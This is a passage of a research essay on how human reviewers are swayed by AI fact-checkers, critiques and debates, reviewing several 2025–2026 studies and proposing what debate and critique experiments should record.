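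The second study is stronger evidence of confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers gave a probability before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

A starting bias alone would fade as people read, so the drift must have pointed toward the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues think that people noticed whatever supported the model's claims and discounted the rest. Alternatively, a model may fail on exactly those questions where the sources that are easiest to find point to the wrong answer, which would mislead even someone with no prior opinion.

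Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and were right 73% of the time, about the same as the main groups. Their results on the dozen or so questions the model got wrong could help distinguish the two explanations, though their overall accuracy can't. If they got most of these questions right, seeing the model's answer probably biased the research, but if they got most of them wrong too, the sources are the more likely cause. This would be a rough test, because there were only ten people and their accuracy ranged from 50% to 90%.

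Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research, but the list did not improve their accuracy. The instructions set a target of 20 minutes and few people chose to work longer, so a difference in caution probably did not mask a benefit. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would usefully guide a nonexpert, so a better list might still raise the rate at which people learn.

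### Google DeepMind's ten rater experiments

Varying which parts of an aid's output people see is another way to separate checking the aid's answer from following it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments at Google DeepMind that did this, each with a different group of raters. Raters judged whether a sentence written by an AI was factually accurate. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60% of the time.

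Unaided raters were right on 71% of the sentences that the fact-checker got right and about 61% of those it got wrong. When raters saw the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence, they were right on 79% and 64%, respectively. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they were right on 86% of the sentences it got right but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it got wrong.

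Converting these results to log odds and splitting them as before gives a rough comparison:

| Shown to raters | Gain in checking, g | Pull of the verdict, p |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and evidence | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 0.07 | 0.84 |

The evidence mostly helped people check, while the full output mostly made them follow it. This is the clearest case among these studies of two versions of an aid working differently, and Jain and colleagues reach the same conclusion from accuracy alone. But accuracy alone cannot show where the 0.27 came from. The log odds of being right equal caution times drift rate, so raters who were only more cautious would also seem to have checked better. The quotes may simply have led raters to spend longer on each sentence.

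Raters completed an average of 14.2 ratings per hour across the ten experiments, or about one every four minutes. This published average combines all ten displays, so it does not show whether people spent longer with the evidence than without it.

Each experiment had about 72 raters, who rated about 36 sentences each. Jain and colleagues used at most the first 42 ratings per person, so that fast raters would not dominate. The 280 sentences were a little under half of those that raters saw, so a typical rater judged about 16 of them, including six or seven that the fact-checker got wrong. That is far too few to estimate one rater's deference, and four-minute reviews are too long for the standard diffusion model. But each experiment collected nearly 2,600 ratings. If each rating had a time attached, researchers could compare the displays using the joint model of accuracy and time from educational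 testing.

Response times would also help explain the result of the debate condition, in which raters saw one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. Their accuracy was 65%, not significantly different from the 67% of unaided raters. The debate had no clear effect either when the fact-checker was right or when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored the debate because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. Raters may instead have read both sides and found them equally convincing, in which case the evidence would cancel out. Ratings would be quick if raters ignored the debate and slow if they read it and the evidence cancelled out.

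In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters improved from 61% to 67% on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided ones on those sentences. Greater care should have reduced the verdict's effect if it worked as a starting bias, so this result suggests a drift bias. That inference assumes the bonus made the aided raters more careful, which the accuracy figures don't show.

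The benefits of the aid also did not last. By a later round, practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75% to 83%. The evidence no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate. Some of this would happen even if people used the aid as before, because a pull toward its verdict corrects fewer errors and causes more when people are usually right on their own. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, a pull of 0.8 raises accuracy by about one percentage point for someone who is right on 68% of sentences alone, and lowers it by half a point for someone who is right on 82%. The measured decline was nearer five or six points, so the practised raters probably also did less checking of their own when they had the full output.

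### What debate and critique experiments should record

Some debate researchers now measure judges' accuracy before a debate as well as after it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41% of the time before a debate and 58% after it. Without the first figure, a reader could mistake a judge who already knew the answer for one who learned it from the debate. The two figures show how much accuracy changed, but not whether the debate informed judges quickly or kept them thinking for a long time.

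Critique studies have the same gap even when they report time. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people answer questions, then assess an AI's answers, and finally assess AI critiques of such answers. On one task, average completion time fell from 22.4 minutes for answering to 15.5 minutes for the last stage, even though there was more text to read. On a mathematics task, average confidence rose from 2.2 to 3.6. The critiques may have given people useful information, or people may have copied the critic's verdict and felt reassured by it. Separate results for right and wrong critiques, as in the critique design, would distinguish these explanations.

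A debate or critique experiment could support a much better analysis if it recorded the following for every review.

| Record | Use in the analysis |
|---|---|
| The judge's probability before the aid and after each speech or critique | Starting point, and the movement that followed each argument |
| When each text appeared and when the judge moved on | Reading time, and movement per minute |
| Which side was right, and whether each critique identified a real flaw in the right place | Separate drift rates for right and wrong aids |
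| Whether the judge, a limit on turns or a clock ended the review | Whether the review time says anything about caution |
| What the judge opened, searched for or tested | Whether the judge checked the claims or copied a verdict |
| Judgements of the same items without the aid, with equal time | The aid's effect, apart from extra thinking time |
| Judge, item, order of items and stated penalties | Differences between people and items, practice, and the best level of caution |

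Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of 40% at the start, 70% after the honest debater speaks and 55% after the other side replies. In log odds, the honest speech moved the judge 1.25 towards the right answer and the reply moved the judge back by 0.65. If each took three minutes to read, the honest speech moved the judge about twice as far per minute as the reply did. Over many debates, these figures would show whether truthful arguments have an advantage, and whether it comes from stronger speeches or from judges spending longer reading them.

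The response options need as much thought as the timing. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on each of eight claims and hid the underlying documents behind a click to measure who looked at them. Participants then chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research, so someone certain that the AI was wrong had to press the same button as someone undecided. If there were separate buttons for judging the verdict right, judging it wrong and doing more research, a race model could treat these as different decisions.

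Every judge also needs enough reviews in which the aid is wrong. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, recruited 450 people to report illegal posts, and compared a single AI suggestion with arguments for and against several legal categories. The arguments led to more accurate reports when the AI made an error. The format resembles a debate, and the researchers recorded decision times. But each person who had AI help saw only two illegal posts, one with correct help and one with an error. The researchers can use this design to compare groups, but not to tell whether a particular person generally resists bad arguments or just happened to know that one answer.

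Asking judges for a probability after every speech may change their final answers, because people can become attached to a number they have already given. A researcher can check for this by asking half the judges only at the beginning and the end. If their final answers match those of the other half, the intermediate probabilities are probably safe to use.
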